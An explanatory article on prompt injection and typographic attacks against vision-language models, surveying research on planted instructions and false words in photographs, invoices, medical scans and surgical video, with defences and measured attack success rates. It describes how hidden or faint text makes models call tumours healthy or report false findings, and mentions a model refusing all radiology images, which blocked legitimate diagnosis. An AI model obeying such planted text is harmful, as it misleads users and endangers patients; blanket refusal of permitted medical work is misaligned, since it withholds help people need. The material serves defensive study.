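# Separating instructions from content when images normally contain text

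## Why words in an image can be both content and instruction

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and typed text as input and responds with text or, in some products, with actions such as sending a message, filling in a form or clicking a button. People give these models medical scans, street photographs, tax forms, lecture slides and screenshots of their own desktops. Most of these images contain words, and the model often has to read them to do what the user wants, such as adding up a receipt.

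Because the model can read text in images, strangers can also give it instructions by putting words where a camera or scanner will pick them up, and the model may follow them. Prompt injection occurs when someone plants an instruction in content that the user supplied for another purpose, and the model follows it against the user's wishes. In a typographic attack, someone writes something false in the hope that the model will rely on the text over what the picture shows. Both attacks are hard to defend against because harmful and useful words reach the model by the same route, often on the same page.

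### How a picture reaches the model

The language model works on a sequence of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For typed text, software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. For a picture, the common design uses an image encoder, which cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels on a side, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches (14 × 14). The encoder turns each patch into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that let each one take in information from the others, so the vector for a patch containing half a letter comes to reflect the word around it. A small additional network converts the results into the format of the token vectors, and the software puts them in the same sequence as the typed prompt.

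*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that take several kinds of input, gives a general description of how these models work. Each input Xᵢ passes through its own encoder, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion function combines the results into a joint representation, from which an output layer produces the answer Y. The fusion function can join the vectors end to end or use cross-modal attention, in which one input guides the processing of another. Either way, the whole system is a function Y = F(X; θ), where X is everything the model receives and θ stands for the parameters set by training. The formula has no separate term for authority, so if a model gives more weight to its user's words than to a stranger's, it does so because something in X distinguishes them and θ makes the model respond to that difference.

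Typed conversations mark where each message comes from. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, every message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application sets the role from outside, so a stranger cannot change it by writing text in the message. But a role covers a whole message, and a picture is one chunk inside a message. No field within the picture records that the user cares about the box marked "total due" and that someone else added the line beneath it. The role also reaches the model as more tokens in the sequence, so the model respects it because of training, which does not guarantee that it always will. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from, because everything "gets glued together into a sequence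 of tokens". Willison counts looking at an image among the ordinary requests that expose a model to this weakness.

### Three roles for the same words

Text in an image can be information for the model to use, as when a traveller photographs a departures board and asks which platform the Lyon train leaves from. It can be an instruction the user has asked the model to follow, as when a cook photographs a recipe card and tells a kitchen assistant to set the timers on it. It can also be an instruction from someone with no authority over the task, as when a supplier adds a line to an invoice telling whatever software reads it to approve the payment.

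Grammar does not separate instructions from content. A filter that looked for commands would catch "sign here" on a lease, "stop" on a road sign, "take with food" on a pill bottle and "click to continue" in nearly every screenshot, all of which are ordinary content. Some commands are also worth following. When a model fills in a form marked "use black ink and capital letters", for example, it should use capitals. The filter would also miss many planted instructions, because they need not be phrased as commands. Willison gives the example of a web page that states what the user supposedly wants done with their private data. The text is phrased as a statement of fact, but the model may well act on it.

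Whether words in an image act as instructions depends on who wrote them, what the user asked for, and whether that request covers them. Very little of this is visible in the image itself. The recipe card and the invoice might be printed in the same typeface on the same paper, but the card's timings act as instructions because the cook said "set the timers on it".

Users sometimes paste in an image without typing anything, hoping for a description. OpenAI asks the model to work out what such a user wants, and to make a safe guess or ask a question if it cannot. This is especially awkward when the image contains text, because those words are then the only words in the request. A photographed worksheet sent without comment could be a request to solve the exercises, translate them, or check the answers already written in.

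### Obeying planted words and believing false ones

Text in an image can cause a model to carry out an instruction that its user never gave or endorsed, or to give an answer based on false words rather than the visual evidence. Prompt injection aims to cause the first error, and typographic attacks the second. Jain and colleagues also list the two attacks separately, though they trace both to the part of the model that turns the fused vectors into an answer. Their taxonomy makes a similar distinction at a higher level, between attacks that make the model's answers incorrect and attacks that take control of its behaviour. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they tabulate, 20 target correctness and 14 target control, while most of the others target safety rules or the training process. Images or video appear in 58 of the 65.

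Much of this literature concerns attacks that add a perturbation δ to the pixels and keep it below a small bound, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that a person would not notice it. Writing on a picture is a different kind of tampering and need not stay within such a bound. A person can read it too, and usually sees at once that it is false or out of place. The model may process every letter correctly and still give the words the wrong weight.

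The standard advice for prompt injection is to treat untrusted text as data. If the model does this, a line of text cannot make it send a payment, but the model may still believe what the text says. Suppose a photograph shows a level-crossing gate that is plainly shut, with a notice on it reading "gate open", and a user asks whether the gate is open. The notice contains no instruction for the model to refuse. It is already data, which the model should use to answer the question, so a model that follows the advice exactly can still report that the gate is open.

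Telling the model to trust the picture over the writing does not work as a general rule either. A bottle of clear liquid looks like water, but if the label reads "bleach", the model should believe the label. To resist false words, the model has to judge how likely they are to be true, given who could have put them there and what the rest of the image shows. Resisting planted instructions requires it to judge whether the words have authority, which is easier to write down as a rule. The two problems can also overlap. One of OpenAI's examples of malicious instructions is a comment submitted to a spam filter, which advertises a digital coin and then tells any language model reading it that the comment is not spam. OpenAI classes this as an instruction, although the planted sentence contains no command and the model fails if it believes the claim.

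### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by source. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from the developer who builds an application, instructions from the user, and guidelines that context alone can override. The lowest level has no authority and covers tool outputs, quoted text, file attachments and "multimodal data", which includes images. Any instruction found there "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow". So by default, the model should not follow instructions written in an image, however they are worded.

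Text that has no authority by default can gain some when a person with authority delegates it, as the cook does with the recipe card. The delegation can be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer quotes a customer's stated preferences and asks the model to adopt them for style only. The quoted preferences include a polite closing line and whatever shipping discounts the customer requests. The correct reply uses the closing line and refuses the free shipping, so the model has to follow one sentence of a short passage and disregard the next. The same applies when the passage is in a photograph, although the model must first read it.

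Delegation can also be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. For instructions in tool outputs, OpenAI wants the model to ignore those clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should act on its best guess and state its assumption prominently. This approach depends on judging relevance and intent, and an attacker who knows the task can plant an instruction that looks relevant.

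OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026 with the one announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), so the wording quoted above is a year older than the current document. The new edition groups the guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports an updated chain of command and a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. OpenAI also made smaller revisions between the two editions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to the problem of belief than anything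 in the ranking of authorities.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies less on fixed rankings. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) expresses the hope that Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rule its developers might have written, and to act well where such rules would fail. Most of the document therefore sets out considerations to weigh. This approach suits text in images because the role of the words depends on the situation. However, it also relies more on the model's judgement when an attacker is trying to mislead it.

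These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the text.

### The families of defence

The formula Y = F(X; θ) is a convenient way to sort the defences. An engineer can change the input X, change the model, or limit the effects of the output Y.

The easiest change to the input is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions it finds in the image. Willison doubts that anyone can rely on this, because a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways.

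Delimiting puts markers around untrusted content so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. A developer can put markers around any span of typed text, but markers around an image enclose everything in it, such as both the amount due on an invoice and a planted instruction.

Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted content so that every part of it carries a signal of its origin. The developer explains the transformation in the prompt and tells the model not to follow instructions in text in that form.

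OCR-stripping uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts text in images into machine-readable characters, to find the words in an image, then removes or covers them before the image reaches the model. This also removes useful words unless a further step selects which ones to keep.

Training changes the model's parameters, θ, by giving the model many examples of planted text and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that looks for weaknesses in the company's models so that OpenAI can fix them before wider release.

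Privilege separation allows only a component that never reads untrusted content to act. A different component reads the picture but cannot act, so even if an instruction in the picture deceives it, it cannot directly send or buy anything.

### Two measures, and why one is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Task accuracy is the share of the user's tasks that the model gets right. Careful studies measure it both with and without an attack.

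Attack success rate and task accuracy can each mislead when reported alone. Suppose a pharmacy tests a model on 200 photographed prescriptions, asking for the drug and the dose, and 100 of the photographs contain a planted instruction. If software discards every photograph before it reaches the model, the attack success rate falls to 0 out of 100, but the model also reads 0 of the 200 prescriptions. Real defences are less extreme, but some get part of their low attack rate in the same way, by reducing how much the model can read. A model can also have a low attack rate because it can't read handwriting and so misses handwritten instructions.

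When a false label fools a model about what a picture shows, the user gets a wrong answer, so the failure affects both the attack success rate and the model's accuracy on the user's task. A planted instruction can succeed without affecting the user's task. For example, a model can total an invoice correctly and also follow a planted instruction to approve the payment. A study that scored only the totals would record no error.

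An attack success rate also depends on the attacker. A fixed attack is written in advance, while an adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence it faces. OpenAI said it built its automated attacker partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A score near zero on such a test is little evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. Even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

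Task accuracy can also be misleading. A model that can't see the image would still get about half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so accuracy is only meaningful compared with chance. The choice of tasks matters more. If the test questions are about colours and shapes, OCR-stripping will appear to do no harm, even though the model could no longer tell a customer the price on a tag.

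## Photographs and street scenes: learning when to read and when to ignore

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, matches images to captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training moves the vector for a picture towards the vector for its own caption. To classify a photograph, a program encodes a list of possible labels, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and picks the label whose vector is closest in direction to the photograph's. Developers have since built CLIP's image encoder, or close variants of it, into many vision-language models.

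A photograph of a clock with the word "taxi" beside it fits both the caption "clock" and the caption "taxi" to some degree. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) credits Goh and colleagues (2021) with first showing that a short word written on or near an object could change how CLIP identified the object.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how written words affect object recognition in 1,162 real photographs. Nine people photographed household objects, shop goods and traffic equipment, each next to a sticky note bearing an unrelated handwritten word. The team made a clean copy of every photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models scored 99.2% on the clean copies and 33.9% on the attacked photographs. Guessing would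 have scored about 50%, so the note biased the model towards the written word, which it chose about two-thirds of the time. Across 99 models of this type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

Putting the encoder inside a vision-language model has helped. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of these models the same choice as a typed question. LLaVA 13B, an open model that uses one of the vulnerable OpenAI encoders, scored 98.9% on the clean photographs and 58.0% on the attacked ones. The 34B version, which has the same encoder but a larger language model, fell only to 84.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both scored above 99% on the clean photographs, and 91.1% and 96.8% respectively on the attacked ones. Telling the models in the prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

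### Defences that switch reading off

The early defences were meant to make CLIP ignore text in images. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, changes the labels and leaves the image encoder as it is. It inserts a token before each class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] dog". Training on labelled examples adjusts that token's vector so that CLIP matches an image to the label for what it shows rather than for what is written on it. The method needs a list of class names, which an open-ended question does not provide.

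Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder itself in *Dyslexify*. Each layer of the encoder contains several attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture. An extra vector called the class token collects information from all the patches and becomes the summary that CLIP compares with the labels. Hufe and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could recover the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time. Wang and Ma (2025) report in *Textural or Textual* that such models tell words apart largely by the shapes of their letters, and separate them clearly by meaning only in the final block.

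If writing reaches the summary late and through a few heads, an engineer can cut those heads off. Dyslexify finds them by adding words to 10,000 photographs at a known position and measuring how much of each head's attention falls there. For a head h, the score is

T(h) = Σₓ [ attention to text patches in image x ÷ attention to all patches in image x ].

The procedure tests the heads in order from the highest score down and lists each one that improves accuracy on attacked images when switched off. It stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It then sets the listed heads' contributions to the class token to zero. At most 10.1% of the heads are listed. Accuracy on an attacked version of ImageNet-100, a test with 100 categories of object, rose by up to 22.06 points, while accuracy on the clean version fell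 by less than one point. Hufe and colleagues, who also tested a model for diagnosing skin lesions, recommend the resulting models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, look for the same heads without using class labels. A head's output is a list of numbers, and some directions in that space correspond to concepts. Their method draws many directions at random and asks, for each one, which patches supply it. If Aⱼ is the attention the head pays to patch j, Vⱼ is how much of the direction that patch contains, and F is the attention-weighted average over all patches, then the influence of patch j is

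Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

This value is large when the head attends to a patch that contains more of the direction than average. The method keeps the positive values, averages them separately over patches with and without text, and computes the text patches' share of the total. It then lists the heads whose share is well above that of the others in their layer. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

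Liu and colleagues compared the three defences on five CLIP models of different sizes. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent. RTA-100 contains 1,000 attacked images, and IN-100-Text contains photographs to which an image editor added items such as neon signs and billboards.

| Defence | RTA-100 | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
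| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Concept localization | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Dyslexify had only a small sample of data to work with here. With the full labelled training set it reached 68.5% on RTA-100.

Judging by the last column, all three seem to have almost no downside, but that column only measures whether the model can name objects, not whether it can still read.

The gains also shrink when the encoder is part of a vision-language model. Liu and colleagues switched off the text-carrying heads in seven such models. Qwen3-VL-4B went from 62.95% to 63.92% on attacked questions, and the largest gain for any model was 1.73 points. Accuracy on clean images changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points. All the attacked questions were about objects, so the results do not show whether the altered models could still read a sign with a false word near it. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of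 LLaVA with a different encoder, which had resisted sticky notes much better on its own. The new system scored 45.5% on the attacked photographs, against 54.7% for the original. The experiment was small, with one language model and no tuning.

### Two questions about one photograph

Waseda and colleagues, some of whom work at the self-driving company Turing, argue that the field's tests are flawed because they ask only about objects, so a model can score well by ignoring text. A self-driving car has to notice the pedestrian and also read the speed limit. In their example street scene, the correct answers are that the car may proceed and that the limit is 20 km/h. A model with no defence gives the right limit but wrongly answers that the car must stop. A model that ignores text correctly answers that the car may proceed but gives the limit as 60 km/h.

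Their test, RIO-Bench (short for Read-or-Ignore), uses the same photographs for both sorts of question. It builds on TextVQA, an existing set of questions about the writing in everyday pictures. Those pictures come from Open Images, which also lists the objects in each one, so Waseda and colleagues could add a question about an object to every question about writing. One form of the object question offers four options, with the three wrong ones taken from nearer and more distant branches of a tree of categories. The other form is an open question about which objects are visible. The validation set has 3,166 photographs.

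A program then adds a false word to copies of each photograph, without covering any of the original writing. For the object question, the word names one of the wrong options. For the reading question, a language model supplies a plausible wrong answer. This gives four conditions:

- Object-Clean asks about an object in the original photograph.
- Object-Attack asks the same question with a false object name added, which the model has to disregard.
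- Text-Clean asks about the writing in the original photograph.
- Text-Attack asks the same question with a false answer added, so the model has to read one piece of text and disregard another.

Suppose a photograph shows a road sign with the number 617 on it, and someone has added the words "fire hydrant". A model is asked whether the object is a traffic sign, a fire hydrant, a house or a boy, and then what number is on the sign. A model that always ignores writing correctly answers "traffic sign" but can't find the number. One that always relies on writing reads 617 correctly, but only after mistaking the sign for a fire hydrant. Each gets one question right, but a test with only the object question would have scored the first model 100% and the second 0%, and a test with only the reading question would have reversed those scores. If the added text were "300" instead, even the model that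 always reads would have difficulty with the second question, because it would find two numbers and need a way to pick the one on the sign.

The benchmark scores multiple-choice questions as usual and gives a reading answer full credit when it matches the answers of at least three out of ten people. For the open-ended object question, it subtracts credit if the answer resembles the planted word. On that measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 59.6 on clean photographs to 26.0 on attacked ones.

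### Are better readers easier to mislead?

Evidence conflicts on whether models that read text in images well are more easily misled by false text. Westerhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA models with larger language models were better at both reading text and resisting false text. From the 7B to the 34B version, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.3% on TextVQA and from 58.4% to 84.9% on the sticky-note photographs. But they also cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues, which found that models that read better were more susceptible.

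RIO-Bench also shows no clear link between how well a model reads and how easily text misleads it. Of the six models tested, LLaVA-1.5-7B had the lowest score on clean reading questions (49.5%) and the highest on attacked multiple-choice object questions (73.7%). SmolVLM-2B read much better (72.3%) but had the lowest score under attack (51.3%). Those two results suggest that better reading makes a model easier to mislead, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.0% on reading and still got 72.4% under attack, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

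The conflict may come partly from differences between the attacks. Kimura and colleagues tested prompt injection, where poor reading offers some protection because the model must read a whole sentence correctly to obey it. The sticky notes carry only a word or short phrase, which even a model that reads poorly can pick up, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs the word against the object. Better reading could make prompt injection easier, while a stronger language model could make the sticky-note attack harder.

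### Training a model to choose

Waseda and colleagues tried three defences on all six models. The first is a prompt from earlier work that has the model describe the visual content in detail and then answer from its description. This takes about twice as long as answering directly. The second, ignore-text training, fine-tunes the model on 16,000 attacked object questions. The third, selective training, uses the same number of examples, but half are attacked reading questions. Both kinds of training add small sets of new parameters and leave the original ones fixed. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, selective training took two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

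The results for two of the models, in per cent, with multiple-choice scores for the object questions:

| Model and defence | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no defence | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, description prompt | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ignore-text training | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
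| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, selective training | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, no defence | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, description prompt | 94.6 | 78.7 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, ignore-text training | 96.8 | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, selective training | 97.2 | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |

The two kinds of training give nearly the same results on object questions but very different results in the reading columns. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost most of its ability to read after ignore-text training, while selective training lowered its reading score on clean photographs by about one point. In one of the paper's examples, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown a computer with "iMac" on it and the false word "dell" added. Asked for the name of the monitor, the original model answered "Dell". After ignore-text training it answered "computer monitor", which describes the object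 but does not answer the question. After selective training it answered "iMac".

The skill carried over unevenly to other tests. On Typo-D, a separate set of typographic attacks, selective training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 73.9% to 98.0%. Its average on four tests of diagrams, charts, documents and infographics barely changed, from 85.1% to 84.7%, whereas ignore-text training lowered it to 77.6%. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained less on Typo-D, from 48.5% to 62.5%, and lost 2.5 points on the other four tests.

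Some of these scores are suspiciously high. After selective training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on the hardest attacked object questions (99.2%) than on the clean ones (98.0%). It also scored higher on attacked pictures (98.0%) than on clean ones (94.5%) in Typo-D. The planted word always names a wrong option, in both training and testing, so a model could learn to reject any option it sees written in the photograph. Waseda and colleagues report no test in which the added word is true, as the words on most shop signs are. The same software also adds the words in training and testing, so the model may partly be recognising how they look. Nobody adapted the attack to the trained models. Although driving motivates the work, the questions concern ordinary photographs, many of them of bottles, shopfronts and screens.

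### Where the choice takes place

A further experiment helps explain why changing the encoder did so little for vision-language models. When Waseda and colleagues applied selective training only to the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on attacked object questions fell from 65.9% to 62.3%. When they trained only the language model, it rose from 65.9% to 98.5%, and accuracy on attacked reading questions rose from 78.1% to 84.7%. In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture without the question, so it cannot adjust to whether the user is asking about the object or the writing, and can at most weaken text for every question.

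In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) remove that limitation by giving the question to the encoder. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write some 16.4 million questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, then trained the encoder to turn a picture and a question into a vector close to that of the answer. Given an apple with an "iPod" label stuck to it, the encoder focuses on the label when the question is about text and on the apple when it is about fruit.

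So far this has improved the reading of text more than the ability to ignore it. On ImageNet pictures with a false class name written across them, accuracy at reading the name rose from 10.48% to 38.99%, while accuracy at naming the object when told to ignore the text rose from 48.31% to 51.48%. The encoder also got worse at ordinary classification. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, one version scored 49.32% with no question and 68.18% with the best instruction Mao and colleagues found.

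Both approaches require access to the model's parameters, which customers of a commercial model do not have. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) work on the image instead. They first altered the planted words in 600 attacked images. Changing the words' appearance, such as by blurring or rotating them, raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. Destroying or replacing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

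QuISE therefore asks the model which text in the picture could affect its answer to the current question. It then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different, irrelevant words. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture. Across four models, the method corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by attacks, and introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack.

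The fallback is meant to protect the model's ability to read text in images. If someone asks for the speed limit and QuISE replaces the number on the sign with two unrelated words, the two answers will probably disagree or make no sense, so QuISE keeps the original answer. This also limits the defence, because if a false number hangs beside the real one and QuISE replaces both, it falls back on the answer the model gave when the false number was still in the image.

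## Medical scans: planted instructions and false reports

Scanners and hospital software often print text on scans, such as which side of the body is shown, and staff may add labels or pen marks. Doctors also want to know what a colleague wrote about an earlier scan. A vision-language model that helps doctors therefore has to read this text, so an attacker can plant an instruction to call an organ healthy, or a false report that a tumour is present or absent.

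### Instructions to call a tumour healthy

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested planted instructions on models from 2024. They used images of confirmed malignant lesions from 18 patients, with three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, endoscopy pictures, photographs of melanomas, and microscope images of tissue. Each model had to describe the image and list any abnormality. In the attacks, an instruction to report the organ as healthy appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before it. A physician checked whether each answer reported the lesion.

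The 594 attacks made all four models miss many more lesions:

| Model | Lesions missed, no attack | Lesions missed, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues count only the rise in the miss rate as attack success, which is 67% for GPT-4o. This excludes lesions the model would have missed anyway, so the figure is lower than a plain count of the answers the attacker wanted.

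On GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint writing that most people would overlook worked about as well as clear writing. It was much less effective on the two Claude models, possibly because they could not read it.

The team also wanted to test Google's Gemini 1.5, but its safety rules blocked radiology images. Refusing these images prevents the attack, but it also prevents the model from making a diagnosis.

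### An ethical reminder and a second opinion

Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences, separately and together. The first was a sentence added to the prompt reminding the model of its ethical duties as a medical system. With it, successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 35 of 54 attempts (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%). It did not protect the other three models.

The reminder does not mention text in images. It may have worked because calling a visible tumour healthy is plainly wrong, which gives a model a reason to refuse if it detects the conflict, but not if it accepts a false report as true. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment research explains why the reminder helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did not help Claude 3 Opus, which is also an Anthropic model.

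The second defence was a supervisor, another copy of the model that received the image and the first answer, with instructions to look for malicious content. It could then repeat the answer or write its own. The supervisor failed for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core, both alone and combined with the reminder.

Every image in the experiment contained a malignant lesion, so a defence that made a model report disease in every picture would have scored perfectly. Even the good result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore doesn't show how often the reminder would have led the model to report disease in healthy patients.

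Text that misleads a model can also mislead a supervisor that looks at the same image. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a system that sorts photographs of skin lesions into cancer and non-cancer. A search tool finds the five most similar photographs in a reference collection and takes their majority diagnosis. A vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med-7B, then examines the photograph and the search results and gives its own diagnosis. A simple safety check compares the two diagnoses and raises an alarm if they differ.

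With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers always match. Let *t* be the share of cases in which only the search tool is wrong, *m* the share in which only the model is wrong, and *b* the share in which both are. The comparison can then catch at most this fraction of the faulty cases:

(t + m) ÷ (t + m + b).

Paul and colleagues wrote a false diagnosis on each of 344 test photographs. One version of the system cropped each photograph to the lesion before searching, which kept the false text legible. Both diagnoses were wrong in 55% of all cases and 71% of failures, so comparing them could catch at most 29% of failures. The other version searched with a shrunken copy of the whole photograph, in which the text was harder to read. Both diagnoses were then wrong in 43% of failures, so comparing them could catch at most 57%. The two versions were almost equally accurate on clean photographs,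 so a standard test would not have revealed the difference.

Adding the search tool made the system less accurate under attack. The vision-language models on their own were 74% accurate on clean photographs and 38% accurate on attacked ones, averaged over cancers and non-cancers. With the search on cut-out lesions, the figures were 77% and 25%. The false text steered the search towards photographs with the wrong diagnosis, which the models then used as further evidence.

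A program that only checks whether an image contains writing did better than the comparison, flagging 83% of the attacked photographs and 5% of the clean ones. It suits close-up photographs of skin, which seldom contain writing, but it would constantly flag ultrasound scans with printed labels.

### False findings in scans and surgical video

In the 2026 studies, the planted text is more often a false finding than an instruction. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and analysed 27,000 answers. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis. Here, sensitivity is the share of tumours a model finds, specificity is the share of tumour-free scans it correctly clears, and the false-positive rate is the share of tumour-free scans in which it reports a tumour.

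The median model performed poorly even on clean scans, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 59%. When a false radiology report was visible in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain, so their specificity fell to zero. The median attack success rate was 97%. Text that human reviewers could not see was less effective, but it succeeded in 57% of attempts and raised the median false-positive rate from 41% to 84%.

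Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, found similar effects in video. They tested models on eight tasks using 100 clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy, most of them 30 seconds long. The tasks included spotting a sponge or needle in the abdomen, detecting bleeding or polyps, naming the stage of an operation, and rating the surgeon's skill. The attacks were false statements about the clip, placed either in the typed prompt or on screen as if another monitoring system had produced them. The on-screen statements appeared for a single frame, for the first half of the clip, or throughout.

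The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all tasks and three runs. It leaves out the 7% of responses that Qwen 2.5-VL withheld.

| Model | No attack | Typed statement | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
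| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 70 | 21 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

A 30-second clip has about 750 frames, yet false text in the first frame alone lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's score by 31 percentage points. Filtering each frame therefore has to be very reliable, because one missed frame can change the answer.

A further test shows that false text can make a model miss bleeding or report bleeding that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A false all-clear on the bleeding clips reduced accuracy from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 100% to 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL. A false alarm on the other ten reduced it from 90% to 67% for Gemini and from 70% to 3% for Qwen. In an operating theatre, the first error could delay treatment and the second could interrupt a normal operation.

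Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in February 2026 on models that were not the newest at the time. That April, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 through their public websites. The 52 images were close-ups of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half benign moles. The attack added one word, the wrong diagnosis, and accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%. A word in the file's metadata, which is stored with the picture but not visible in it, had practically the same effect, so a defence that cleaned only the visible image would have missed it.

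Güler and colleagues call this a worst case, because the attacker always knew the correct diagnosis and planted the opposite. Even so, the results undermine two common ways of spotting an unreliable answer. One is to ask the model how confident it is, but average confidence under attack stayed at or slightly above its level on clean images. The other is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. Over three attempts, the models' answers conflicted in 15% to 25% of cases on clean images, but on attacked images all three matched in 98% to 100% of cases and were nearly always wrong.

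### Why a rule against commands does not stop a false report

OpenAI's rule against following instructions in images covers "call this scan healthy" but not "healthy liver, no lesions". The second is worded like a radiology report, which is legitimate evidence that a doctor would want the model to use.

Believing such text can even be reasonable. As an illustration, suppose a model's own reading of skin lesions is right 60% of the time, while labels on such pictures are right 95% of the time. The lesion looks benign to the model, but the label reads "malignant". If the two kinds of error are independent and half of all lesions are malignant, the odds that this one is malignant are

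(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 12.7,

or a probability of about 93%. The model should follow the label. If its own reading were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would give about 16%, and it should trust the picture. Güler and colleagues' models were close to the first situation, since they were right only about 60% of the time without an attack. The attack broke the assumption that labels are usually true, and nothing in the picture revealed this.

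But poor image recognition does not explain all the failures. In the bleeding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5-VL recognised every bleed in the clean clips, yet false text lowered their recognition rates to 57% and 42%. A model that recognises bleeds this well should give text so much weight only if the text is almost perfectly reliable.

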